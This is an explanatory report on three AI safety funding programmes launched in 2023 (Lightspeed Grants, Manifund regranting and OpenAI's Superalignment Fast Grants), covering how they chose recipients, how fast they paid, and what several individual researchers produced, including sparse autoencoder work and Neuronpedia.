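# What came of the new funding routes for individual AI safety researchers opened in 2023

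## What new ways to fund individual safety researchers opened in 2023?

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including future systems that may outperform the people who are supposed to control them. Many safety researchers work at AI companies, universities or nonprofit institutes. Others are independent researchers, who have no employer and live on grants while they write papers, build tools or learn enough to be hired. In 2023 three programmes began funding independent researchers and organisations faster or with less central control than existing funders did. Lightspeed Grants opened in June, Manifund's regranting programme in July and OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants in December. Together they announced about $17 million.

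### Funding for individuals before 2023

An independent researcher looking for a salary would usually have started with the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which collects donations from the public and from foundations and has a handful of part-time managers who decide where the money goes. The fund is part of the "longtermist" wing of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Longtermists give great weight to the distant future. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal (2023), the outgoing chair, counted the fund among the first to make small grants to individuals. After she became chair in February 2021, the fund replaced its three fixed application rounds a year with applications open to anyone at any time. It made 34 grants in 2020, worth about $1.3 million, and 263 in the year to March 2023, worth about $9.1 million.

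Researchers usually received a stipend for some months or a year. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund's payout report for the preceding sixteen months, describes several. Alexander Turner, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), had received three grants of about $30,000 each between 2020 and 2022 before the fund approved $220,000 for a full year. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of alignment, got $100,000 to cover half her stipend for two years, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute paid the other half. Oliver Habryka, the manager who evaluated both grants, used industry pay minus 30% as his starting point. He also thought the self-employed should get about 20–40% more than employees, because they pay for their own health insurance, payroll taxes and administration.

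Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), which gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, was far larger than the LTFF. It spent over $70 million on AI safety in 2022, compared with the LTFF's roughly $5 million, and its median AI safety grant that year was $239,000, compared with $19,000. It did fund individuals, but researchers it didn't already know had no obvious way to apply. In a public question session in September 2023, the LTFF's managers said that Open Philanthropy had no open call for direct AI safety work and was very short of grantmakers. Much of its money for individuals reached them indirectly through the LTFF, since it supplied around 45% of that fund's money in 2022.

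The third established source, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), distributes money largely from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. At first it could pay only charities (*Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open*, 2019), though a sister body made smaller grants to individuals, according to the EA Forum's *Survival and Flourishing* entry. The main fund's restriction remains, so an independent researcher must have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before applying (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026). A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives a grant on someone's behalf and passes it on, normally for a fee.

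### After FTX

For most of 2022, the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a fourth source of funding. It distributed about $100 million in six months, according to a figure Manifund later used for comparison. It also popularised regranting, in which a donor or platform gives a budget to an individual, the regrantor, who decides alone which projects to fund. A grant from such a budget is called a regrant.

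FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) quoted their open letter, in which they warned that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". The collapse therefore hurt future applicants and also people who had already arranged their lives around a grant, who all had to look for replacement funding at the same time. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* estimates that several hundred million dollars a year in expected funding disappeared.

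The remaining funders became more cautious just as demand on them rose. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments that month, including those on AI risk, but continued to make some time-sensitive grants. More projects were competing for its money, so it would have to fund a smaller share of them, and a fall in Meta's share price had already reduced what it had to spend. It invited people who had lost FTX money to apply, but stated in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees* that they would face the same standard as everyone else, and that the standard was rising. Karnofsky (2023) announced the end of the pause on 30 January 2023 in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*.

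The funding shortage lasted longer at the LTFF. Applications rose from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month by early 2023. Bergal and colleagues report that at the end of 2022 the fund raised its bar to a level that would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. By 3 July 2023 it held just under $1 million in reserve, about one month's spending, and had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared the new bar. EA Funds (2023), the LTFF's parent organisation, explained in an appeal that summer that Open Philanthropy had stopped guaranteeing the fund a fixed sum and had instead offered to add two dollars for every dollar from other donors, up to $3.5 million. Habryka noted in the appeal that part of the backlog came from MATS participants who wanted money to continue work they had begun in the programme, which pairs new alignment researchers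 with experienced mentors. He considered their applications urgent and better than usual.

The LTFF's response times don't show how much longer people waited because of FTX, since they combine the months before and after its collapse. The median reply took 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, and the mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, which implies that a minority waited very long. Bergal says the fund became markedly less reliable in the eight months after the collapse. There were more applications, each decision was harder with less money available, and at least one manager was busy dealing with the aftermath. But she thinks the main problem began earlier, because people worked on the fund only three to ten hours a week alongside their main jobs while the number of grants multiplied. The collapse made this problem worse, and more money alone would not have fixed it.

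Money and the attention of people able to judge applications were both scarce in mid-2023, which matters for judging the newcomers. The shortage of money eased fairly soon. By 13 September, EA Funds counted about $3.3 million in additional money for the LTFF, including matching, and Zhang no longer considered the fund severely constrained for the following six months. Bergal had mentioned turning the LTFF into a collection of independent regrantors as one possible remedy for the shortage of attention, though she did not expect to push for it herself. She also hoped that new funders would take over some of the fund's role.

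### The three programmes

Lightspeed Grants opened first, calling for applications in early June 2023 with a deadline of 6 July. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, ran it under Habryka, and Tallinn was the main funder. The round offered $5 million in total, in grants of $5,000 to $5 million. Habryka based his case for the programme on his years of grantmaking at the LTFF and SFF. He said that forms were needlessly complicated, answers could take months, and donors often waited to see whether somebody else would pay first. He described the programme as a kind of spin-off from SFF and a way to create competition between methods of distributing money from Tallinn and other donors.

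Unlike SFF, Lightspeed accepted applications from people and projects without a charitable sponsor, which mattered a good deal to individuals. Hack Club Bank would act as sponsor for successful applicants who needed one. Lightspeed looked for projects with some chance of improving humanity's long-run future, so AI safety researchers were competing with people working on pandemics, among others.

Manifund announced its regranting programme about a month later, around 8 July (Austin, 2023). Manifund is a charitable offshoot of Manifold Markets, a site co-founded by Austin Chen where people bet play money on future events. In May, Chen and his colleagues had met a donor, known publicly only as "D", who liked the Future Fund's regranting and wanted to sponsor regrantors. D gave about $1.5 million. With smaller contributions added, Manifund planned to allocate around $2 million over the second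 half of the year (Manifund, 2023).

The launch cohort had 14 regrantors with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. Manifund's own review of 2023 describes two tiers. Five large regrantors, chosen by D, could direct up to about $400,000 each from a pool of $1.4 million, which was not enough for all five to reach that limit. Eleven small regrantors had about $50,000 each from a pool of $400,000, which Manifund provided mainly from a general support grant it had received from SFF. Anyone could also post a proposal on the site for regrantors or members of the public to fund. Manifund expected to be a good fit for people and organisations that needed $1,000 to $200,000, which covers most of what an individual would ask for.

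The third programme came from OpenAI, a company with a direct interest in the results. Its Superalignment project studied how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. On 14 December 2023, it offered $10 million for outside research on that problem, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google (Aschenbrenner, 2023, *Superalignment Fast Grants*). The announcement offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applications closed on 18 February 2024. Applicants needed no previous experience in alignment, and OpenAI said that it particularly wanted newcomers.

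Its scope was the narrowest of the three. OpenAI wanted technical work, for example on interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model), using AI systems to help people check other AI systems' work, and whether a strong model can learn properly from a weaker supervisor. The $100,000 minimum also set it apart. That was about five times the LTFF's median AI safety grant in 2022, and it ruled out researchers who needed only enough to cover a few months' rent.

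| | Lightspeed Grants | Manifund regranting | Superalignment Fast Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | Early June 2023 | Early July 2023 | 14 December 2023 |
| Deadline | 6 July 2023 | None; open call | 18 February 2024 |
| Organiser | Lightcone Infrastructure | Manifund | OpenAI |
| Main backers | Jaan Tallinn | Anonymous donor "D"; Manifund's own budget | OpenAI and Eric Schmidt |
| Announced sum | $5 million | About $2 million | $10 million |
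| Grant size | $5,000 to $5 million | $1,000 to $200,000 expected | $100,000 to $2 million; student fellowships of $150,000 |
| Who could apply | Individuals, nonprofits, projects without a sponsor | Individuals and organisations | Individuals, academic labs, nonprofits, graduate students |
| Field | Humanity's long-run future, including AI | Mainly AI safety and governance, forecasting, biosecurity | Technical alignment of superhuman AI |

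The AI Safety Fund, another scheme from late 2023, had over $10 million from AI companies and philanthropists. It is not a main case here because the 11 grantees in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* are all organisations or universities.

Together, the three programmes announced about a sixth of what the Future Fund had distributed in half a year. They did not displace the older funders. For 2024, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates $63.6 million in AI safety funding from Open Philanthropy, $13.2 million from SFF and $4 million from the LTFF.

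### How much was for individuals, and how much was new

Only part of the money in each of the three programmes went to individuals, as Manifund's figures show most clearly. It reports just over $2 million in grants to 54 projects in 2023, and $1.57 million for technical AI safety across the whole site. Of that $1.57 million, $400,000 bought computing and other supplies for a group of MATS scholars under one mentor, Ethan Perez, $190,000 went to MATS itself, and $143,000 helped start Timaeus, a research organisation. Together, these three items make up a little under half of the technical safety total. Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher who studies the inner workings of language models, received $25,000 from a regrantor and another $25,000 from a private donor.

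Lightspeed's call for applications suggested a similar mixture. Habryka listed seven earlier LTFF and SFF grants as examples of what he hoped to fund. Two had gone to people working under their own names, Daniel Filan for a podcast and Robert Miles for videos and podcasts, and the other five had gone to organisations or teams. At OpenAI, labs and nonprofits could apply for the same grants as individuals. The student fellowships went to individuals, but doctoral students have a university and a supervisor, so they are not independent researchers in the sense used here.

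The new programmes also shared money and people with the older funders. Tallinn was already giving through SFF, and SFF funded most of Manifund's small regrantors. Habryka was still an LTFF manager when he launched Lightspeed. Evan Hubinger and Adam Gleave, two of D's five large regrantors, had both been LTFF managers, and a third, Leopold Aschenbrenner, worked at OpenAI and helped set up the Superalignment grants. A researcher known to this circle could have had several chances at funding, which makes it harder to tell what any one grant achieved.

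Grantmakers call what would have happened without a grant the counterfactual. A grant may have made all of a researcher's later work in the field possible if they would otherwise have left, but it only saved them a month if another funder would have paid them the same amount a month later. Funders admit that they can rarely observe which would have happened. When EA Funds presented a list of its own best grants, it thought it fairly likely that any given one of them would have found money elsewhere in some form.

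Follow-on funding, the money a recipient later raises from other funders, is easier to see. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* relies on it heavily, citing a $160 million grant that came after Timaeus merged with another organisation, Resolution. A later grant shows that another funder came to value the work, but it doesn't show whether the first grant made the work possible, since a funder with the same contacts and tastes might have backed those people anyway.

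## How did each programme choose recipients, and how fast did it pay?

If another funder would eventually have paid a researcher anyway, a new programme could help mainly by paying sooner. All three programmes advertised speed. Manifund let one person approve a grant, Lightspeed shortened the application form and named a date for its answers, and OpenAI promised to reply within four weeks of its deadline.

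The LTFF, the natural comparison, had a median response time of 29 days. Its managers scored each application and the fund paid for those with a high enough average, according to a reply to Manifund's launch announcement from someone who had worked on the fund. Bergal and colleagues put the acceptance rate for the sixteen months to April 2023 at 37.4%, or 50% excluding applications that managers rejected at a first look. The fund recommended $13.0 million in grants over the period but paid out $12.16 million, and Turner's approved $220,000 was still unpaid when the report on it was published.

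### Manifund: one regrantor decides

Manifund expected most regrants to start with a conversation between a regrantor and the person who wanted funding. A researcher who knew no regrantor could post a public proposal on the site for one to take up. Either way, the regrantor decided alone and wrote a public explanation of the grant. Manifund's staff then checked that the grant was legitimate, legal and in line with the charity's mission.

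That check provided little independent review of the research. Manifund admits that it finds its regrantors' decisions hard to judge, because it chose people who know their fields better than it does. Once a grant passed, Manifund credited the money to the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdrew it to a bank. According to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*, staff also get the grant agreement signed, make the bank transfer and handle fiscal sponsorship.

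Nearly all of this was public, including the proposal, the amount, the names of both parties and the regrantor's reasons. Manifund sent people with sensitive projects to other funders. One reader of the launch announcement pointed out that openness exposes some applicants more than others, since a grant is much easier to find with a search engine if the recipient has a rare name than if they are called John Smith. Chen, who preferred to keep almost nothing private, put the chance that the policy would change within a year at perhaps 30%.

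Whoever chose the regrantors therefore held most of the power to choose recipients. D picked the five with large budgets. Manifund picked the eleven with $50,000 budgets and deliberately included people who had never made grants before. It expected some of them to do little and planned the pool accordingly. In the first week after the launch, 15 people applied for a budget (Austin, *What we're funding (week 1)*, 2023), and Manifund took on two of them. The regrantors were volunteers. The FTX Future Fund had paid its regrantors, but Chen suspected that its pay scheme had created bad incentives.

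Two of the $50,000 budgets went to Manifund's own staff, Chen and his wife, Rachel Weinberg. A reader objected that this looked like favouritism, given her lack of grantmaking experience. Chen replied that they needed to make grants themselves to build a good site for other regrantors, and he invited people to judge the grants she had made. The objection has some force, but the critic could look up every grant in question, which would not have been possible with most other funders.

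Solo decisions worked best for small sums. A regrantor with $50,000 could not pay for a new organisation, so larger projects needed several backers. Three regrantors pooled $310,000 for Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, a progress report from the summer of 2023, mentions "a bit of 'funding chicken'", in which regrantors who liked the same project each waited for the others to pay. Habryka had complained of the same habit among large donors. Joel Becker, one of the small regrantors, writes in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* that he partly got around this by sometimes giving a small sum early to show the others he was interested.

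Regrantors also spent their money more slowly than the procedure allowed. Chen said at the launch that they had had their budgets for a few weeks and were spending them more slowly than he expected. Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application* (2023), from early September, puts total commitments at about $0.8 million. Much of the large regrantors' pool stayed unspent until the last weeks of December, when three of them rushed in recommendations before their budgets expired. Together they recommended more than the pool held, so Manifund had to refuse two grants it would otherwise have approved.

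Manifund doubted that the best opportunities had all turned up at the end of the year. D had chosen people with excellent credentials, but they were busy, and $400,000 was too little to justify much of their time. The main exception was Hubinger, who made nine grants. Manifund had raised his budget and Marcus Abramovitch's by $50,000 each during the summer to reward their early choices. By 2025, it was explicitly looking for regrantors who could spend at least five hours a month talking to recipients and writing up grants (Manifund, 2025).

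### Lightspeed and the S-Process

Lightspeed ran a conventional round with a deadline, but tried to make applying easier. Habryka thought applicants should need one or two hours to explain their project, why they were suited to it and roughly how they would spend the money. They could edit the form after submitting it, and procrastinators could fill it in at a weekly online session. Manifund's own application, which Manifold Markets put online, shows how rough a budget could be. It divided a request for $500,000 into about 60% for new regrantors, 30% to top up the good ones and 10% for operations.

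About five evaluators then assessed the roughly 600 applications. Lightspeed and its funders chose evaluators for their general reasoning ability and for knowing many of the applicants or their referees. None of the evaluators took part in SFF's neighbouring rounds, so anyone who applied to both was assessed separately by different people.

Lightspeed turned its evaluators' opinions into sums of money using a version of the S-Process, the method SFF uses in its own rounds. When a reader remarked that the method described in Lightspeed's call for applications sounded like the S-Process, Habryka agreed that the two had a lot in common that round. SFF's evaluators, called recommenders, each state how much good a further dollar would do for each applicant, and the figure normally falls as the applicant gets more. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), an algorithm then lets the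 recommenders take turns, each giving the next portion of money to the applicant where they think it would do the most good.

Suppose two recommenders, Rosa and Tom, have $100,000 each and take turns handing it out in steps of $50,000. Three researchers have applied. The table shows how much each recommender values the first, second and third $50,000 for each applicant, in arbitrary points.

| | Rosa's values (1st, 2nd, 3rd $50,000) | Tom's values (1st, 2nd, 3rd $50,000) |
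|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 10, 7, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Applicant B | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 7, 2 |
| Applicant C | 6, 4, 1 | 6, 4, 1 |

Rosa goes first and gives A $50,000, a grant she values at 10. Tom gives B $50,000, which he values at 9. On Rosa's next turn, she values a second $50,000 for A at 7 and a first $50,000 for C at 6, so she gives the money to A. Tom gives B a second $50,000 for the same reason, and the money runs out. A and B have $100,000 each, and C, the only applicant both recommenders like, has nothing.

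A committee that averaged the scores would have split the $200,000 differently, giving $100,000 to C and $50,000 each to A and B. The highest averages are 6 for C's first $50,000, 5 for A's first, 4.5 for B's first and 4 for C's second.

C does better under the S-Process if the recommenders have more to spend. With another $50,000 each, Rosa would give hers to C, because a third $50,000 for A is worth only 2 to her. Tom would then value a second $50,000 for C at 4, which is still more than B's 2, so C would end up with $100,000 too. An applicant whom everyone finds decent therefore gets paid only after each recommender's favourites have had enough, and may get nothing in a tight round. SFF intends this. It says the method favours things that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund", and that the results don't represent the group's average opinion.

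When several recommenders wanted to fund the same organisation, Lightspeed's version split the cost between them. Each recommender first spent their whole budget as if nobody else were giving. If four of them each gave $1,000 to the same organisation, it received $1,000 in total, and each of the four got $750 back to spend on their next choice. The algorithm repeated this until there was almost nothing left to return. In the example with $150,000 each, Rosa and Tom would each give C $50,000, get half of it back, give that to C too, and repeat until C had almost $100,000, the same result as taking turns.

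The funders decided how much money each recommender controlled, read the recommenders' reasoning, and could change the total afterwards or pull out. Lightspeed had announced $5 million but finally recommended $9.62 million, set in two instalments. In SFF's own round that half-year, the recommenders' figures led to $223,000 for Max Tegmark's group at MIT, but Tallinn kept to the $1 million he had already decided to give it.

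Although their procedures differed, Lightspeed and Manifund both let one enthusiast get a project funded even if others were indifferent. Lightspeed's recommenders had the advantage of comparing all the applications side by side, and its algorithm decided who paid for what, so nobody gained by waiting for someone else to go first. But applicants had to wait until everyone had finished.

### Money before the round ended

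Lightspeed applicants in a hurry could ask to skip that wait by ticking a box for a "venture grant" and explaining the urgency. A separate group of people could then pay at once. Lightspeed had no such group yet, so it used the members of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) speculation grants programme. A speculation grant is a quick grant that one person makes from a personal budget before a funding round ends, and SFF counts it against whatever the round later recommends. SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* warns that these grants are individuals' choices and may not match the fund's longer-term view.

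In 2023, speculation grants counted toward the amount a round later recommended. AI Impacts, a research group, had received a speculation grant of $72,000 when the round recommended $179,000 from Tallinn, so it was due the remaining $107,000. MATS had received a speculation grant of $885,000, which was more than the roughly $346,000 that Lightspeed and SFF later recommended between them, so it kept the grant and got nothing on top. A speculation grant can therefore bring forward money that a round would have given anyway, or raise the total above that amount.

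SFF gives its grantors a reason to predict the round well. A grantor's budget grows if the S-Process later values their grant highly, and shrinks if it doesn't. SFF calls these adjustments "impact futures". Manifund's rewards for good regrantors depended on the judgement of its staff and donors, while SFF's depend on a later panel of recommenders. The panel still judges how promising the grant looks to other grantmakers, and may do so well before anyone knows what the recipient has produced.

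The quick route has since become a much larger part of SFF's system. By February 2025, about 40 people had a combined budget of roughly $20 million, up from $4 million at the start, according to the fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*. Organisations can apply at any time of year. *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*, a listing for applicants, says a decision can take as little as a week, though there is no fixed timetable. For its 2026 rounds, SFF guarantees consideration only to applicants who have already won a speculation grant through this route.

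### OpenAI's deadline

OpenAI asked for one application, which it described as simple, and promised an answer within four weeks of the application deadline. It listed the research directions it most wanted to fund, but named no outside reviewers and did not explain how it would compare a professor's proposal for $2 million with a student's request for a fellowship. As far as the announcement shows, its own staff made the decisions. OpenAI provided neither public reasons from a regrantor nor a table of recommended amounts, so applicants had less guidance than in the other two programmes.

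The four weeks OpenAI promised ran from 18 February 2024 to 17 March. For someone who applied on 18 February, the promised wait was about as long as the LTFF's median. Someone who applied when the programme opened on 14 December 2023 could have waited 94 days without OpenAI breaking its promise.

### Promised and recorded waits

The programmes' figures are hard to compare because they count from different starting points. The LTFF took applications all year and its 29 days is a measured median, whereas OpenAI's promised four weeks ran from a common deadline. Lightspeed accepted applications for only one month, so a researcher who lost a grant in August 2023 could not apply. Manifund's figures cover only the last part of the process, after a regrantor is interested.

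| | Promise or claim | What is on record |
|---|---|---|
| LTFF | Comparison only | Median response of 29 days; some approved grants still unpaid |
| Manifund | Under two weeks after the first conversation (2023); under a week from recommendation to bank account "when needed" (2025) | Individual cases and one recipient's praise; no median |
| Lightspeed, urgent requests | Answer within 14 days | Notice to over 200 applicants on 29 July that quick grants had ended |
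| Lightspeed, other requests | Answer within 60 days | An answer to one applicant on 8 August; no dates of payment |
| OpenAI | Answer by 17 March 2024 | Only the promise |

Lightspeed seems to have kept its main promise. In late July it told applicants to expect a decision around 14 August and money by the end of that month. It sent at least one answer on 8 August, 33 days after the deadline, though someone who applied in early June would have waited about two months by then. That email bounced, and the applicant, who wanted to test wastewater for disease in Nigeria, heard nothing for several months and learned what had happened only after asking in public. There is no record of whether successful applicants had their money by September, and SFF's table of awards gives the amounts in each tranche but no dates.

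The fast track did less well. More than 200 people, about a third of all applicants, had asked for a quick grant as well as a place in the full round. Habryka had expected to answer them within 14 days, but had warned that this might mean rejecting many of them. A fast refusal has some value, since it lets a researcher look elsewhere. On 29 July, 23 days after the deadline, Lightspeed told these applicants that the period for quick grants had ended and that any money would now come through the full round, so most of them had to wait for the ordinary decision.

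For Manifund there are scattered cases, and their speed varied. Perez approached Aschenbrenner about money for his MATS scholars' computing, and a couple of days later Aschenbrenner recommended the first $200,000. That is far quicker than any committee in this comparison, but Perez was a well-known researcher asking someone who already admired his work. Bloom waited longer, because the project reached its minimum funding goal only the month after Abramovitch committed his half of the money, when the private donor, Dylan Mavrides, added the other half.

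In 2025, Manifund said that in urgent cases it could get money from recommendation to bank account in under a week. In a progress report from the summer of 2023, however, it said it was unhappy with its response times and asked applicants to send a reminder if they had heard nothing for a week. Wise, a company that many small organisations use for international transfers, had just closed Manifund's account, so paying people abroad had become slower to arrange or more expensive. By the end of 2023, Manifund thought its recipients got their money faster than those of some other funders in effective altruism, but it did not say how much faster.

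Recipients caused some of the delay. By its 2023 review, Manifund had sent $2.06 million to projects, and people had withdrawn $1.62 million from the site. The rush of grants in December probably explains part of the gap. One of Becker's regrants, $2,500 for a news site based on forecasts, was still unclaimed when he wrote about it.

The clearest testimony from a recipient is a comment under Becker's essay that praises Manifund's staff as prompt and functional. The commenter had dealt with other funders who paid "literally 9 months after they said they would". One satisfied recipient is weak evidence of Manifund's overall speed, and applicants whose proposals found no funder would have had no reason to comment there. Open-call applicants submitted 150 projects in 2023, and Manifund's promise of two weeks did not include the time they waited for a regrantor to notice them.

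## What did individual researchers produce with Manifund regrants?

Manifund sent $2.06 million to 88 projects in 2023. Of these, 34 were impact certificates, an experiment in which investors buy shares in a charitable project and get paid if it later wins a prize. These 34 projects received $45,000 in total. Twenty-seven technical AI safety projects received $1.57 million, an average of about $58,000 each, and ten AI governance projects received $112,000. Some projects are counted in more than one category.

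Manifund doesn't divide these sums between individuals and organisations, but judging by its project pages, individuals received roughly between a tenth and a third of its technical safety money in its first year. Four large items went to teams: $335,000 for Apollo Research, and a combined $733,000 for Perez's MATS scholars, MATS itself and Timaeus. If all four count as technical safety, they took 68% of the money in that category, leaving at most about a third for individuals. The grants that clearly went to one or two people working under their own names total about $165,000, or a little over a tenth. They include $60,000 for two researchers to write a paper on how to define disempowerment and $30,000 for Lisa Thiergart and David Dalrymple to work on steering AI models by altering their internal activity.

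The table lists six individual grants whose results can be followed.

| Recipient | Raised on Manifund | Planned work | Public output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Bloom | $51,400, including a $25,000 regrant | Six months studying small decision-making models | Two research posts, a set of sparse autoencoders, the SAE Lens library |
| Johnny Lin | $2,500 regrant | Neuronpedia, a game about explaining neurons | Neuronpedia, now a research platform |
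| Robert Long | $12,020, including a $7,200 regrant | Five weeks on AI consciousness | Paper with Ethan Perez |
| Matthew Farrugia-Roberts | $10,650, including a $10,530 regrant | Six weeks on a literature review | Contribution to a research paper; a tutorial. Review: no public output found |
| Zhonghao He | $5,950, including a $1,750 regrant | Linking neuroscience to interpretability | Preprint |
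| Alexa Pan | $3,000 in two regrants | Explainer on China's cyber emergency centre | No public output found |

Bloom, Lin and Long are also on a list of Manifund's best regrants, which Manifund published in 2026 while raising money for the next round. Manifund had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank its past regrants in hindsight, and the list included most of the top-ranked ones. These three regrants therefore went unusually well, and Manifund's account of them needs checking against what the recipients wrote at the time.

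### From gridworlds to sparse autoencoders

Bloom had worked as an independent researcher for about six months when Abramovitch backed him in July 2023. He had studied computational biology, spent two years as a data scientist at a protein research start-up, and helped maintain TransformerLens, a popular free library for studying how language models work internally. DeepMind had recently interviewed and rejected him. Mavrides's $25,000 was the largest gift any private donor made on the site that year, and small donations brought the total to $51,400.

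Bloom works in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations a neural network carries out and how. He planned to study trajectory models, which learn from recordings of an agent's moves and can then choose moves themselves. His agent moved around a gridworld, a very simple game environment made of squares. He hoped to find out how such a model represents a goal, and to apply what he learned to language models, which also learn by predicting the next item in a sequence.

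After a slow first few months and several negative results, Bloom and Jay Bailey, a former software engineer, published "Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT" in October 2023. They had found some of the model's internal representations of the gridworld and could manipulate them. Bloom then studied spelling in language models with Matthew Watkins. These models receive text in chunks called tokens, not as individual letters, yet they contain a good deal of information about how words are spelled. Bloom and Watkins found where GPT-J stores this information and edited it. When they deleted a letter from it, the model tended to name a later letter from the same word, which they had not expected. Researchers who find a concept inside a model may therefore still not know what will happen when they change it.

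In his progress report from early 2024, Bloom wrote of these results, "I don't feel that I can claim we moved the needle," and added that other people's progress may have made some of the work redundant. At about the same time, Manifund wrote that he had made good progress and seemed to have lived up to his track record. Bloom's account is more convincing because it is more detailed, and because it is modest even though he had good reason to flatter himself.

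By then he had switched to sparse autoencoders, a new technique for studying language models. He had asked Abramovitch and Mavrides first, and both agreed. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who was mentoring him through MATS, also supported the switch.

The technique is meant to make a model's internal state easier to read. A language model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. GPT-2 small, the old OpenAI model that Bloom studied, uses 768 numbers at each of its 12 layers. The model stores far more than 768 concepts in that list by giving each concept its own pattern across the whole list, so a single number rarely means anything by itself.

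A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, smaller network that separates these patterns. If *x* is the list of activations, the SAE first turns it into a much longer list of features, *f*:

*f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*)

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The SAE then uses the features to rebuild the original list as closely as possible:

*x̂* = *Vf* + *c*

Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *V* and *c* to make the following total small:

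‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

The first part is large when the rebuilt list differs from the original. The second grows with the number and strength of the active features, and the researcher sets its weight, λ. Training therefore leaves most features at zero for any given token, and the few that remain active are often easy to interpret. Bloom's examples were a feature for words that start with "M" and another for phrases associated with Northern England. In a sentence about Manchester, both might be active while thousands of others stay at zero.

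He compared SAEs' importance for neural networks to that of DNA sequencing for cell biology. In early 2024 he released a set for GPT-2 small with about 295,000 features, nearly 25,000 for each layer. He also published the training code and the practical lessons he had learned. He thought these were the best SAEs anyone had made public since Anthropic's paper on the subject. One of his improvements had contained a bug, but he said it did not affect the results.

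Bloom's training code grew into SAE Lens, a free library that researchers can use to train an SAE on any layer of a model, load SAEs that others have trained, and see which features are active in a piece of text. Sharing trained SAEs saves other researchers the cost of training their own. Bloom estimated that one SAE for GPT-2 small could take 12 hours to train on hardware costing $3 an hour, so a set of 12 would cost a little over $400 even if everything worked the first time. Training SAEs for larger models costs far more.

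Bloom acknowledged that the method might not work as well as people hoped. An organism should survive if someone sequences its DNA, prints a copy and puts it back, but a model performs worse when researchers replace its activations with an SAE's reconstruction, so the SAE must have lost something. He also worried that a process designed to produce features people can understand might misrepresent how the model divides up the world.

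Manifund credits its grant with SAE Lens and with Bloom's part in Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. The grant covered his switch to SAEs and the first version of the code. But DeepMind released Gemma Scope in July 2024, about a year after the regrant, and by early 2024 Bloom also had a Lightspeed grant for a further six months and Nanda as a supervisor. Bloom had earlier said that Nanda disagreed with a suggestion that Bloom might learn more working independently than in an organisation. Bloom's best-known work came after he found a mentor, which gives Nanda's view some support.

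*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists Bloom as a co-author from Decode Research. Decode Research's projects include SAE Lens, and Nanda, by then a Manifund regrantor himself, gave them about $7,000 in August 2025, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. Bloom now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI.

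Lucy Farnik's project also changed direction, with far less money. She wanted to find hidden goals inside models during an interpretability PhD, and asked for up to $38,000 towards her salary. She received $1,590. Her closing report on Manifund describes work on SAEs in MATS, also under Nanda. She was trying to switch features off without adding noise to the results, and offered newcomers experiments they could code in an afternoon.

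### Neuronpedia stops being a game

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer who had founded several apps, built a working version of Neuronpedia before he asked Manifund for money. It was a game about the neurons of GPT-2 small, the individual units whose activity interpretability researchers try to explain. GPT-4 had already written explanations, but many were poor. Players looked at the texts that activated a neuron most strongly and tried to write a better explanation. A program then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activity on those texts, and more accurate predictions earned higher scores.

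Chen gave Lin $2,500 from his own regranting budget as a retroactive grant, which pays for work already done. Chen estimated that the three or four weeks of software engineering behind the site would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 on the open market. He was impressed by how polished the site was and by Lin's record of finishing apps, but had little idea whether the game would be useful for AI safety. Anton Makiievskyi, a donor, commented on Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders* that he enjoyed the game but could not see how naming neurons would help, and asked why the model couldn't write the explanations itself.

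Makiievskyi's doubts about the game turned out to be reasonable. At one point Lin counted about 20,000 explanations and 10,000 checks of them, but he was already adding tools for researchers, who had begun to look beyond single neurons. Then he and Bloom put Bloom's SAEs on the site. Neuronpedia generated a dashboard for each of the roughly 295,000 features, where anyone could see which texts activated the feature or test it on new text. Lin dropped the game and turned the site into a reference and research tool for people who use SAEs.

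The two grants were separate, and Manifund doesn't claim to have introduced Bloom and Lin. But their projects fitted together well, because Bloom had far more features than he could look at by himself and Lin already had a site for browsing a model's parts.

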